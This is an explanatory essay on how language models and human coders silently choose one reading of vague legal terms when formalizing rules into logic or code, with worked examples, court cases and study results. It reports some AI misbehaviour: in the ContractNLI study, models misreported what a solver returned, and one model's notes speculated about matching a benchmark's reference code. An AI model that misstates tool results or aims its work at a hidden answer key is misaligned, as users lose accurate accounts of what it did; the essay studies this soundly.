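# Vague Terms in Machine-Formalized Rules: Silent Choices of Meaning and How to Expose Them

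## What it means to choose a reading silently

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, such as a speed limit or a refund clause in a contract. Formalizing a norm means writing a version of it in logic or code that a machine can evaluate, so that someone can enter the facts of a case and get back a verdict. Both the process and the result are called formalization. People have done this by hand for decades. In the 1980s, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The work is still slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. A language model can draft the same pages in moments, a process researchers call autoformalization.

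Written rules contain words such as "reasonable", "harm" and "promptly", which people can mostly use without agreeing on their limits. A program needs a defined limit or a way to ask a person for a decision. If a language model decides what "promptly" means and delivers only the finished code, the code's users aren't told that a choice was made.

A norm is different from the sentence that states it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry, an email is a string of signs, but the request someone makes by sending it is not. A formalization encodes what someone took a sentence to require, not the sentence itself, and two careful people may read the same sentence differently.

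### A rule in formal notation

Horner and colleagues write norms in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logics deal with obligation, permission and prohibition, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion can give way when a stronger rule points the other way. A rule has the form

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is a label, a₁ to aₙ are the premises, all of which must hold, and c is the conclusion. The operators [O], [F] and [P] mark a statement as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and a minus sign negates it. Two rules from their work on an Australian telecommunications code look like this once they have labels:

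```
r1: complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)
r2: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

Under r1, a supplier must not close a complaint. Under r2, the supplier may close it if the consumer consents. The rules conflict when the consumer has consented, so the logic also needs a superiority relation, a list of which rule beats which. Here r2 has to beat r1. To establish a conclusion, one finds an applicable rule for it and shows that every rule for the opposite either does not apply or is beaten by a stronger rule.

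Expressions such as consentConsumer(X) are predicates, or named yes-or-no conditions. The logic takes their values as given, so r1 and r2 cannot determine whether a consumer who mutters "fine, whatever" over the phone has consented.

### How words leave a case undecided

An "open term" is any expression that leaves such questions undecided, and a "reading" is one definite meaning that someone can give it. There are several kinds of open term, and they need different repairs.

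A vague term has clear cases and borderline cases but no sharp limit. The encyclopedia entry uses the example of worn tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald. The problem also arises in law. In 1975 the US Supreme Court required a "prompt" decision by a judge on whether the police had probable cause for an arrest without a warrant. A federal district court ordered Riverside County, California, to provide the decision within 36 hours and gave no reasons for the figure. The appeals court agreed, on the ground that the paperwork of an arrest takes no longer than that. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) the Supreme Court extended the limit to 48 hours, explaining that states need flexibility to combine the decision with other hearings but have no legitimate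 interest in holding people for long periods without cause.

Under the Court's ruling, a decision within 48 hours can still come too late if the detainee proves unreasonable delay, and after 48 hours the government has to show an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance. A coder who reduced the ruling to "hours ≤ 48" would leave out both conditions.

"Reasonable" is harder to code than "prompt" because a programmer can set a threshold for "promptly" in hours, but "reasonably practicable" has no obvious scale. According to the encyclopedia, lawmakers seldom write "bald" into a statute. They either set a tread depth or use an abstract standard such as careless driving, which requires whoever applies it to work out what care drivers owe one another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that such expressions are not vague. According to the encyclopedia, they are vague, since the tyre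 argument also applies to "careless".

A wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, even if each is precise and has no borderline cases. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) takes an example from the work of Layman Allen and Charles Saxon: "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply." This could mean that applicants need both degrees or that either one is enough. A formalization has to use AND or OR, and defining "degree" more precisely would not help anyone choose between them.

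Sometimes a rule lacks a detail. A policy might require a hearing within two days of arrest without specifying whether Saturday counts. Riverside County's policy explicitly excluded weekends and holidays, so a person arrested late in the week could wait five days for a decision, and seven over Thanksgiving. One could also call the missing detail an ambiguity in the word "day", since the distinction between missing details and ambiguity is not sharp. Usually, a rule with a missing detail reads clearly until someone tries to compute with it.

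A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts settle whether the predicate applies (Shapiro and Roberts, *Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019). The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in a 1945 paper. He imagined checking the statement that there is a cat next door by seeing the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. If it then grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, it would be unclear whether it was still a cat. The term "open texture" loosely translates Waismann's German phrase *Porosität der Begriffe* (porosity of concepts), and William Kneale suggested it, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

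Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remove. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. Rules cannot remove open texture in the same way, because nobody knows in advance what doubts will arise. Waismann's example was "gold", which is used precisely but still has open texture, since a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and emit a new kind of radiation. Ben-Yami's *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects to parts of this account, including Waismann's picture of open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The practical contrast survives the objection, because a drafter can define "promptly" more precisely today but cannot list the inventions of the next thirty years.

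In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who later adopted the phrase "open texture", imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of settled meaning and the rest a penumbra, where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply. He wrote that applying a rule in the penumbra "cannot be a matter of logical deduction", and that someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case.

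Hart thought that deduction could not settle whether roller skates count as a vehicle. A formal rule yields verdicts only by deduction, so if a program returns "forbidden" for roller skates, someone already decided that question when they wrote down what counts as a vehicle.

Even the core can be open to doubt. Schauer (2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart. Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary sense of single words fixes the core of a rule, and asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was about memorials.

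In one British case, the courts had to decide whether a legal definition covered one of these unexpected objects. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", the wording at issue in ICLR's *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). Cell nuclear replacement, the technique behind cloning, produces an embryo from an unfertilised egg. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that such organisms fell outside the definition. The *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report* records that the High Court accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords rejected it. According to the summary titled *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn reasoned that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking",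 so that its words can cover present-day conditions.

Whether this was open texture is contested. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a commentary on the website of the British charity Progress Educational Trust, points out that the Warnock Report had discussed the technique in 1984, and concludes that Parliament meant fertilisation as a real limit. If so, the definition already answered the question and the Lords overrode it. Either way, a literal formalization with "fertilisation is complete" among its premises would have given the same answer as the High Court, and would have kept giving it after the Lords ruled the other way.

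### One rule, two formalizations

The following rule is invented, for an imaginary online service:

> The operator must promptly notify affected users of an incident that causes harm, unless notification is not reasonably practicable.

Suppose two people, or two runs of the same language model, formalize it. Each result is a candidate, one of several formalizations of the same norm. In words, the first candidate, D1, is: if the incident caused financial loss or injury and notice was practicable, notice must come within 24 hours. The second, D2, is: if the incident caused financial loss, injury or distress and notice was practicable, notice must come within 72 hours. In the notation above a comma joins premises that must all hold, so each kind of harm takes a rule of its own:

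```
D1:  financialLoss(X), practicable(X) ⇒ [O] notifyWithin24h(X)
     injury(X), practicable(X)        ⇒ [O] notifyWithin24h(X)

D2:  financialLoss(X), practicable(X) ⇒ [O] notifyWithin72h(X)
     injury(X), practicable(X)        ⇒ [O] notifyWithin72h(X)
     distress(X), practicable(X)      ⇒ [O] notifyWithin72h(X)
```

Both readings are legitimate. Lost money and broken bones clearly count as "harm", but distress is a borderline case. Including it would cover leaked medical records, but could also require a mass mailing after every brief outage. A 24-hour deadline gives users a chance to cancel a stolen card on the first day, but an operator may need 72 hours to find out whom the incident affected. American courts that had only the word "prompt" to interpret arrived at different limits, 36 hours and 48, though neither misunderstood the word.

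In the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), courts split in the same way over a noun. According to the encyclopedia, Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, although the law required "vehicles" to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, whose aims included protecting road surfaces. Both courts seem to have thought they were applying the word Parliament had used.

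Suppose a user loses money in an incident and the operator notifies them 30 hours later, when earlier notice was practicable. The operator has broken the rule under D1 but complied with it under D2. A solver, a program that searches for facts that make a formula true, can look for such conflicts automatically. An operator who has only D1 enters the facts and gets "violation", with no indication that "promptly" could also mean within 72 hours. An operator who has only D2 gets "compliant", also with no indication of the other reading. Auditing the logic would not reveal the problem either, because every deduction under both D1 and D2 is valid.

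Some choices are harder to notice because D1 and D2 both make them. Both drop the word "reasonably", so a person who has to enter a value for "practicable" might answer yes where notice was possible only at ruinous expense, although the original wording would arguably excuse the operator. Both leave out when the clock starts, which might be at the incident or at its discovery. Both also make practicability a premise, so no duty arises until someone establishes that notice was practicable. One could instead write a general duty to notify plus a stronger rule that lifts the duty when notice is not practicable. The duty would then stand if nobody knows whether notice was practicable. "Unless" is compatible with both arrangements, but they place the burden of proof on opposite sides, and the Supreme Court in the Riverside case thought that burden important enough to spell out.

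### When a term gets its meaning

A term can acquire its definite meaning at two moments: when someone encodes the rule, or when someone applies the encoded rule to a case. Janeček and Sartor explain the difference with Hart's park. Their example system is of the older kind, in which people write the rules by hand, and it contains one rule:

```
Rule 1: x is prohibited in the park IF x is a vehicle.
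```

John wants to enter the park with a racing bike. The system can't draw a conclusion about the bike from Rule 1 until it has the information that the bike is a vehicle. If the meaning of "vehicle" is still open, the program displays a question asking John whether his device is a vehicle. John says yes, and the program concludes that the park is closed to the bike. John, or an officer handling his case, has interpreted the term.

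Alternatively the knowledge engineer, the person who builds the rule base, interprets the term in advance and adds a second rule:

```
Rule 2: x is a vehicle IF x is a bicycle.
```

The question on John's screen is now whether the device is a bicycle. He can answer that easily and may never realise that anyone had to think about the word "vehicle". The conclusion is the same as before.

If little Tom arrives with a child's bike, an officer who had to judge whether it is a vehicle could easily say no. Under Rule 2, the officer can only confirm that it is a bicycle, so the ban applies. Janeček and Sartor point out that an overbroad interpretive rule is hard to set aside unless the system allows exceptions. Defeasible logic allows them through its superiority relation, but this helps Tom only if someone thought of children's bikes and wrote a stronger rule exempting them. Whether the engineer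 or the officer should hold this interpretive power is a separate dispute.

Encoding a term early also excludes incompatible readings of it, which Janeček and Sartor trace to the logic itself. A logically consistent deductive rule base can contain a term that is open to several interpretations, but it cannot contain several incompatible interpretations of that term. Once it includes Rule 2, for example, it cannot also include the view that bicycles are not vehicles. The formalism keeps no record of the discarded reading, which only a comment or a separate document could preserve.

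Most real formalizations settle some vague terms at encoding and leave others until the facts are entered. D1 defines "harm" with a list and "promptly" with a number at encoding, but leaves practicability to whoever enters the facts. Someone still has to decide the terms left for later. Linna and Linna (2025) observe in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not decline to rule on the ground that the law is unclear. A user who can only answer yes or no is in much the same position. But that user at least sees the question, whereas D1's user is never asked what "promptly" means because the encoding has already fixed it.

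Silent resolution means choosing one reading of an open term in a formalization without reporting that other readings were possible. A competent reader must be able to defend those other readings. If a model writes OR where the text allows only AND, that is a mistranslation and should be corrected. A formalization that leaves the term as an explicit question for the user has not resolved it, so there is nothing yet to report. A silent choice may be a good one, and whoever made it may not have noticed making it, as probably happens often with "harm". If D1's author adds the note "distress excluded and 24 hours chosen; the rule defines neither 'harm' nor 'promptly'", the resolution of those two terms is no longer silent, although the code and its verdicts stay the same.

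## Where a formalization fixes a meaning, and how often models do so unannounced

Some of the choices in D1 and D2 are visible in the code and others are not, so a reviewer has to know where to look. A formalization fixes a meaning in seven main places, and the rule about notifying users can illustrate each one.

### Where the meaning enters

The easiest choice to spot is an invented number. The rule requires notice "promptly", and D1 has 24 hours. In the code, an invented number looks the same as one the drafter wrote. If a second rule did set a limit of 24 hours, both formalizations would contain the same line, and only someone with the text of both rules could tell which line is open to challenge.

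A formalization can also turn an open class into a closed list. D1 replaces "harm" with financial loss and injury. Its author may have meant these as examples, but no rule in D1 creates a duty for any other harm, so they work as a definition. If a dating site leaks its members' private messages and a marriage breaks up, D1 requires no notice. "Affected users" is also an open class. D1 and D2 let whoever sends the notice decide who is affected, and the sender will probably write to account holders and miss the person whose phone number a friend uploaded.

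A formalization can omit words, as both candidates did with "reasonably". References to time are especially easy to lose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a language model to formalize short statements, and the code included time only when the prompt required it, although legal statements almost always apply to some period.

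Choosing a number also means choosing whether the limit itself is included. D1 could test `hours < 24` or `hours <= 24`, which give different results for a notice sent at exactly 24 hours. If the operator's log rounds down to whole hours, a notice sent after 24 hours and 50 minutes passes `hours <= 24`. Safety requirements have the same problem. A set for dialysis machines in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has one air-detection threshold for "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

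The grouping of "and", "or" and exceptions can change far more cases than an endpoint. Suppose the drafter narrows the notification rule to an incident that "causes harm and exposes payment data or health data". If "harm" goes only with payment data, a leak of health data requires notice even when it hurts nobody. If "harm" goes with both, a harmless leak never requires notice. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests models on tax laws with this pattern and no comma. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so a coder who copies the words in order, without brackets, requires notice for harmless leaks of health data.

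The scope of an exception can also be ambiguous. "Unless notification is not reasonably practicable" could lift the whole duty or only excuse delay. Suppose an attack locks the operator out of its customer records for two weeks. D1 and D2 can only require notice within a fixed time or not at all, so here they require none. If the exception only excuses delay, the operator has to write to its users once it recovers the records.

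Programs also need a policy for facts that nobody has entered. Many rule systems treat a fact as false unless someone can prove it, which logic programmers call negation as failure. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had AI agents formalize articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and ran the results through an evaluator of this kind. In their notation the notification rule could look like this:

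```
{ "p": "must_notify_users",
  "op": "ALL",
  "conditions": ["incident_causes_harm"],
  "exceptions": ["notice_not_reasonably_practicable"] }
```

The rule applies only if all its conditions hold and no exception does. On the morning after a break-in, the operator often does not know whether anyone has been harmed. The evaluator finds no entry for incident_causes_harm, treats the condition as false, and returns no duty at the time when a warning would help most. This default decides whether an operator in doubt has to warn people, which the rule's wording leaves open. On practicability, the same default works against the operator here and in the operator's favour in D1, so the default is a premise of the formalization.

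Finally, a formalization can keep the vague word as the name of a predicate:

```
D3:  causesHarm(X), reasonablyPracticable(X) ⇒ [O] notifyPromptly(X)
```

D3 keeps "reasonably" and adds no number or list. But, as with John's bike, someone still has to answer yes or no for causesHarm. If another language model does so when it turns an incident report into a list of facts, the silent choice has only moved from the rules to the facts.

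### What a reader of the code can see

A reader who has the code but not the original rule is in the following position:

| Choice | Trace in the code | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | The number | There is a limit, but its origin is unclear |
| Closed list | The items listed | What counts, with no hint of what someone left out |
| Dropped qualifier | None | Nothing |
| Endpoint | `<` or `<=` | Which side the endpoint falls on, if the reader thinks to check |
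| Grouping | Brackets or separate rules, sometimes neither | One grouping, with no sign that the sentence allowed another |
| Unproved facts | Usually none in the rules, because the evaluator applies the default | Nothing, until someone runs a case with a fact missing |
| Vague predicate name | The vague word | The term is open, and someone else will have to apply it |

A reader who sees just the rules can tell that a term is open only from the vague predicate name. A careful reader who compares the rules with the original text can also catch the number, the list and the missing word. The default for unproved facts is harder to catch because it appears in neither.

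Running the code exposes only some errors. In the Wolfram Language exercise, a program failed at once when the model called a function that did not exist. But the researchers accepted the model's code as correct for three of four test statements where it was wrong. All three programs ran and looked plausible, though one of the checks was trivially true, and the errors came to light only during preparation of the paper. A defensible reading that someone else would reject is even harder to notice than these plain mistakes, since no test output looks wrong.

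### Why models settle a term instead of flagging it

Models can sometimes produce the other readings, so an inability to see them does not fully explain silent choices. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* reports that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in 2024 that models predicting logical forms could recover more than one meaning for sentences with ambiguous grouping. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) adds a step before code generation in which the model names each ambiguous phrase, explains why it matters, asks a question and proposes two interpretations. Six models, run ten times each with at most three reports per run, produced 172 of a possible 180 reports. The models may partly have been filling a quota, so the total is weak evidence that they recognise real ambiguities, but it does show that they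 offer alternatives when prompted.

Without such a step, models mostly go ahead without asking. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) reports that code models usually generate code instead of asking clarifying questions on HumanEvalComm, a benchmark built to test whether they ask when programming tasks have inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete requirements.

The formal language has also been observed to affect which meaning a model chooses, though only in one case. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares Qwen3.6-Flash's formalizations in two languages of a programming task whose description leaves open how to treat an empty word. The model's answers agreed strongly within each language, but an interpretation that was frequent in direct formalization was no longer dominant in one of the two. Sampling only one language would have shown near-consensus and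 no sign of a second reading.

Other explanations rest on argument. One is that the task asks for a single output. The final prompt that Horner and colleagues used on the Australian telecommunications code told the model to return one XML paragraph of rules, in four steps: define the predicates, set the if-then structure, identify the obligations and permissions, and write the rules. None of these steps gives the model a place to note that a word could mean something else. Their experiments don't show whether this is why models leave their choices of meaning unannounced, because they didn't run the same rules with and without a field for alternatives.

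Human annotators under the same constraint also choose one meaning. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-annotated two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. "X if P" can mean that P is enough for X, or that X holds exactly when P does. The annotators had a way to flag such sentences as ambiguous, and did so. Where the context did not help, they chose the first reading.

Many formal languages require definite values. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its constraint language cannot encode "sometimes" or "may eventually", and a deadline field needs a number. This explains why D1 contains 24, but not why there is no comment next to the 24, since programming languages allow comments.

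Researchers' scoring criteria may also discourage models from flagging vague terms. Horner and colleagues scored rules on six questions, including ones about completeness, syntax and predicate names. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which tested models on US food and health benefits, judged the generated code by its accuracy, logical consistency and coverage of the policy. Neither set of criteria gives a model credit for reporting that a term is open.

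A check can enforce one reading of a contested provision. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had language models write programs that decide whether a Korean company was a small or medium enterprise on a given date. When the size limits changed in 2015, a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. It also excluded these firms from the ordinary three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. This may mean they cannot use the grace period while the transitional protection lasts, or that they can never use it.

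Bae chose "never" and built that reading into an automatic check, which sent a program back to the model as faulty if it still treated such firms as small in the 2020 period. Bae also compared both readings with what listed companies disclosed about their own status. The readings gave different answers for 189 company-years, and the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 and the other in 59. A practising lawyer agreed with Bae but recommended presenting both readings. No court or ministry has decided the point, so the check penalised a reading that remains defensible.

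In a related German task, one model's response included working notes speculating about "the benchmark author's reference code". This is only one response, but a model trying to match a hidden answer has little reason to mention another possible answer.

The broadest explanation comes from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), which uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour attribute this to training that penalises hedging, the many deployments that demand a single label, and chat interfaces that lead people to expect one answer. Their paper is conceptual and does not test these causes experimentally. The explanation is plausible, but it does not establish whether a better prompt would be enough to prevent ambiguity collapse in a commissioned formalization.

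### Assumptions that the text does not contain

The most detailed error rates come from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which uses ContractNLI, a dataset built on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a contract passage with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels follow ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 items by a stricter test. A passage P entails a statement H only if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning no situation makes P true and H false. P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and all other pairs are neutral.

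Under this test, 109 labels changed, and 89 became neutral, mostly because the inference needed an assumption the contract did not state. For example, one contract lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state any. Wang and colleagues then added slightly altered statements that supply the missing assumption, bringing the set to 610 items.

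Five models labelled the items directly. In another condition, each model translated the passage and the statement into first-order logic, and the Z3 solver computed the label. The table gives two kinds of error as percentages of all items.

| Model | Neutral labelled as entailed, model alone | Neutral labelled as entailed, with Z3 | Entailed labelled as neutral, model alone | Entailed labelled as neutral, with Z3 |
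|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

When answering directly, the models often treated a statement as established when the contract left a gap. A solver cannot use an assumption that is missing from the formula, so with Z3 the gap usually shows up as a neutral verdict. Using Z3 also led to more errors in the other direction. It raised overall accuracy only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 63.1% to 74.5%. The other four models did worse with Z3, partly because some of their code still failed after three rounds of repair, including 28.7% of Llama's.

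The solver also exposes a gap only if the model leaves it open. One clause required a party to return materials on request within a number of days that the contract left blank. The formalization added axioms, absent from the clause, about permissions, return obligations and duties that survive the agreement. Z3 accepts axioms as given, so a verdict that depends on them looks as well founded as any other. The prompt had told the models to write out assumptions from the legal context, so a reader could at least find the additions.

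In another condition, Wang and colleagues asked each model to run the solver itself and report the resulting label. The share of reported labels that did not match the solver's actual result ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. A user who reads "the solver confirms this" in a model's answer should ask for the solver's own output.

These rates depend on what counts as an unstated assumption, and people disagree about that. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning gave the same label to 81.0% of items, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.627. Most of their disagreements were about whether an item was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled them. Some final labels are also debatable. One passage covers all information disclosed "regardless of the way or form", yet the statement that confidential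 information may include spoken information is labeled neutral. Many readers would say that the passage plainly covers speech, but a model that agrees with them is counted as having added an assumption.

### Rules that pass every automatic check

Nguyen and colleagues examined whole rules. For each GDPR article, a drafting agent wrote a list of facts, a rule in the notation shown above, and a scenario ending in a yes-or-no question. Four other agents scored the scenario, the representation, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and samples averaging above 70 went to human annotators. From 400 such samples, the annotators kept 120 with clear facts and minimal ambiguity, sorted them into good and bad cases, and passed them to a legal expert for review.

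The study concludes that failures came mainly from abstraction choices, such as what the rule treats as one unit, rather than from faulty logic. It does not report how many cases were bad, and it has no agreement figure because each sample had a single annotator. The annotators kept the least ambiguous samples, so the study probably understates how much trouble open terms cause.

In one bad case, a manufacturer hires an outside health provider to assess its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine. The agents' rule treated the whole programme as one unit, so the exception also covered the manufacturer's personnel department, which wanted workers' anxiety scores for staffing decisions. In another, a customer asks for a copy of her data, and the rule made her right to it depend on an identity check. Under this rule she has no such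 right until someone completes the check, when in law the company may only hold back the data. Both rules are legally wrong, so neither counts as a silent resolution. But both had passed the automatic review, and the reviewing agents would have even less reason to object to a defensible choice.

A case about an online pharmacy resembles D3 with a model filling in the facts. A company that sends marketing emails on the ground of a "legitimate interest" must weigh that interest against the customer's rights. The agents entered the result of this weighing as a plain fact, stating that the customer's rights did not override the interest, although she had left the box for marketing emails unticked. The rule then worked as written. Agents also sometimes extracted no facts when the expected answer was "false", since the evaluator returns "false" for anything that has not been established.

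### Vague words that survive translation

Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, used Llama 3.3 70B to translate the UK Highway Code's rules about junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into the logic programming language Prolog. Rule 175 lets a driver continue at an amber light if the car is so close to the stop line that stopping might cause a collision. The model kept that phrase whole as a condition. Rule 171 tells drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic, and the researchers' own translation has the condition "safe gap exists in traffic". They gave the model a hand-made treatment of rule 171 as its worked example.

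In testing, someone specifies in the scenario that a safe gap exists, and the simulated car moves off. The rule is faithful to the Highway Code, but nobody has decided how large a safe gap is, which is the hard part for a self-driving car.

Three reviewers assessed the translations of four rules by majority opinion. They reported no invented content, judged three translations faithful to the source, and found that one left out something relevant. Only one translation was correct Logical English after syntax checking. None of the survey's eight questions concerned open terms, and a translation that copies a vague phrase will normally be judged faithful. Dal Pont and colleagues acknowledge that four rules are too few to estimate a rate.

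Their printed translation of rule 175 also mishandles an exception. One rule requires the car to stop whenever the light is not green, and another permits it to continue at amber when it is very close to the line. Neither has priority, so a car at the line on amber both must stop and may continue. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a model that translated traffic rules into Prolog. The model captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

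Horner and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on three subsections of the telecommunications code. The best configurations reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in an expert encoding, matching both premises and conclusion. All the predicates were correctly labeled as obligation, permission or prohibition. The experiments show less about open terms, because the scoring does not cover them. Here too, vague words remain as predicates, such as acknowledgeImmediately(X).

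The prompt's instruction to split urgentComplaint(X) into complaint(X) and urgent(X) may have created an open term. The telecommunications code capitalises "Urgent Complaint", as drafters do with terms they define. After the split, whoever enters the facts sees "urgent" on its own and may not know there is a definition to look up.

The comparison with the expert encoding also penalised some defensible additions. One clause covers customers who are unhappy with the handling time and customers who ask for urgent treatment. The expert wrote rules only for the first group, and some models lost points for covering both. Horner and colleagues accept that every encoding is an interpretation, and that only a court could supply the authentic interpretation.

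### How far human coders diverge

People who encode law by hand also choose meanings for open terms, and they can choose differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which three experienced coders independently modelled the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. Between 0 and 10% of their terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did. About half of the terms and 3% of the rules matched in meaning. The coders then agreed on a common set of terms and separately encoded the provisions again. This time, 85% of terms and between 26% and 53% of rules matched in meaning.

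Even with a shared vocabulary, about half or more of the legally trained coders' rules did not match, although Bae summarizes the experiment as showing that coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. Part of the gap may be stylistic. Two coders can express the same clause in three rules or in six, and a comparison of rules will then find differences even if every case comes out the same. The percentages therefore do not measure how often the coders would have decided a real case differently, or how often a coder noted that another reading was possible.

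One example from working systems is French family benefits, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko formalized in *Catala* (2021), a programming language designed for law. When they inspected the code for the same benefits in OpenFisca, another rules-as-code project, they found a discrepancy, which Bae describes as a rule missing from OpenFisca. Comparing two programs can reveal an omission like this.

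Later work by Merigoux and colleagues on housing benefits found interpretive "micro-choices", small decisions about meaning that someone has to make to turn the law into code. According to Bae, they found these through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing outputs. Comparing outputs cannot reveal a choice that both programs share, such as leaving out "reasonably" in D1 and D2.

### The missing count

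I found no study that counts how often a language model mentions an alternative reading when it formalizes a norm. The nearest figure comes from ordinary programming. Wu examined 180 programs that language models had written from ambiguous prompts and counted their "implicit assumptions", a concept close to silent resolution. An assumption counts as implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but behave differently on some input. Every program contained at least two such assumptions, and the average was 3.8 (676 in total).

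One of Wu's examples is a seven-line function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It does three things that the prompt did not specify: it returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, and returns an empty list if there is no pair.

The average does not apply directly to legal rules. Wu deliberately chose ambiguous prompts, and people verified the annotations for only 30 of the 180 tasks. The count also includes choices about speed, which appear in 76% of the tasks and often don't affect the answer. But programming prompts rarely contain words like "reasonable", so a count for statutes could be higher.

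Other researchers have measured how often formalizations of the same text differ. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* reports that 12 of 64 dialysis requirements were formalized in more than one way over five attempts, and Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find the facts on which models' versions of EU provisions disagree. Such figures do not show whether a model would have mentioned the alternative, and they omit every term that the model interprets the same way each time.

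## Find the open terms before formalizing

Finding the vague terms that have the same meaning in every candidate formalization requires searching the wording of the norm. The best time to do this is before any formula exists, because a reader who has already seen `hours <= 24` may no longer notice that "promptly" was open to interpretation. A careful person can search one sentence by eye, but for whole statutes and policies, researchers have tried to automate the search.

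### Lists of vague words

Website privacy policies are full of vague phrases such as "from time to time", partly because a company's lawyers cannot foresee every future use of the data. Policy experts had compiled a list of 40 cue words that signal this vagueness. In *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, Lebanoff and Liu (2018) collected sentences with at least one cue word from 100 policies and paid crowd workers to mark every vague term in about 4,500 of them, with five workers per sentence. The workers marked 1,124 different terms, so most of the vague vocabulary was missing from the list, even in sentences that contained a cue word.

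Workers marked "may" as vague more often than any other word, 1,575 times. "We may use your information" leaves readers unsure whether the company will. "Users may post to our website" grants a permission, and Lebanoff and Liu do not count it as vague. A word list that includes "may" flags both sentences. Lebanoff and Liu had conjectured that a word's vagueness depends little on the words around it, and they tested this with two classifiers, one that uses the surrounding sentence and one that labels each word alone. The second must give "may" the same label everywhere, so it will be wrong about one of the two sentences.

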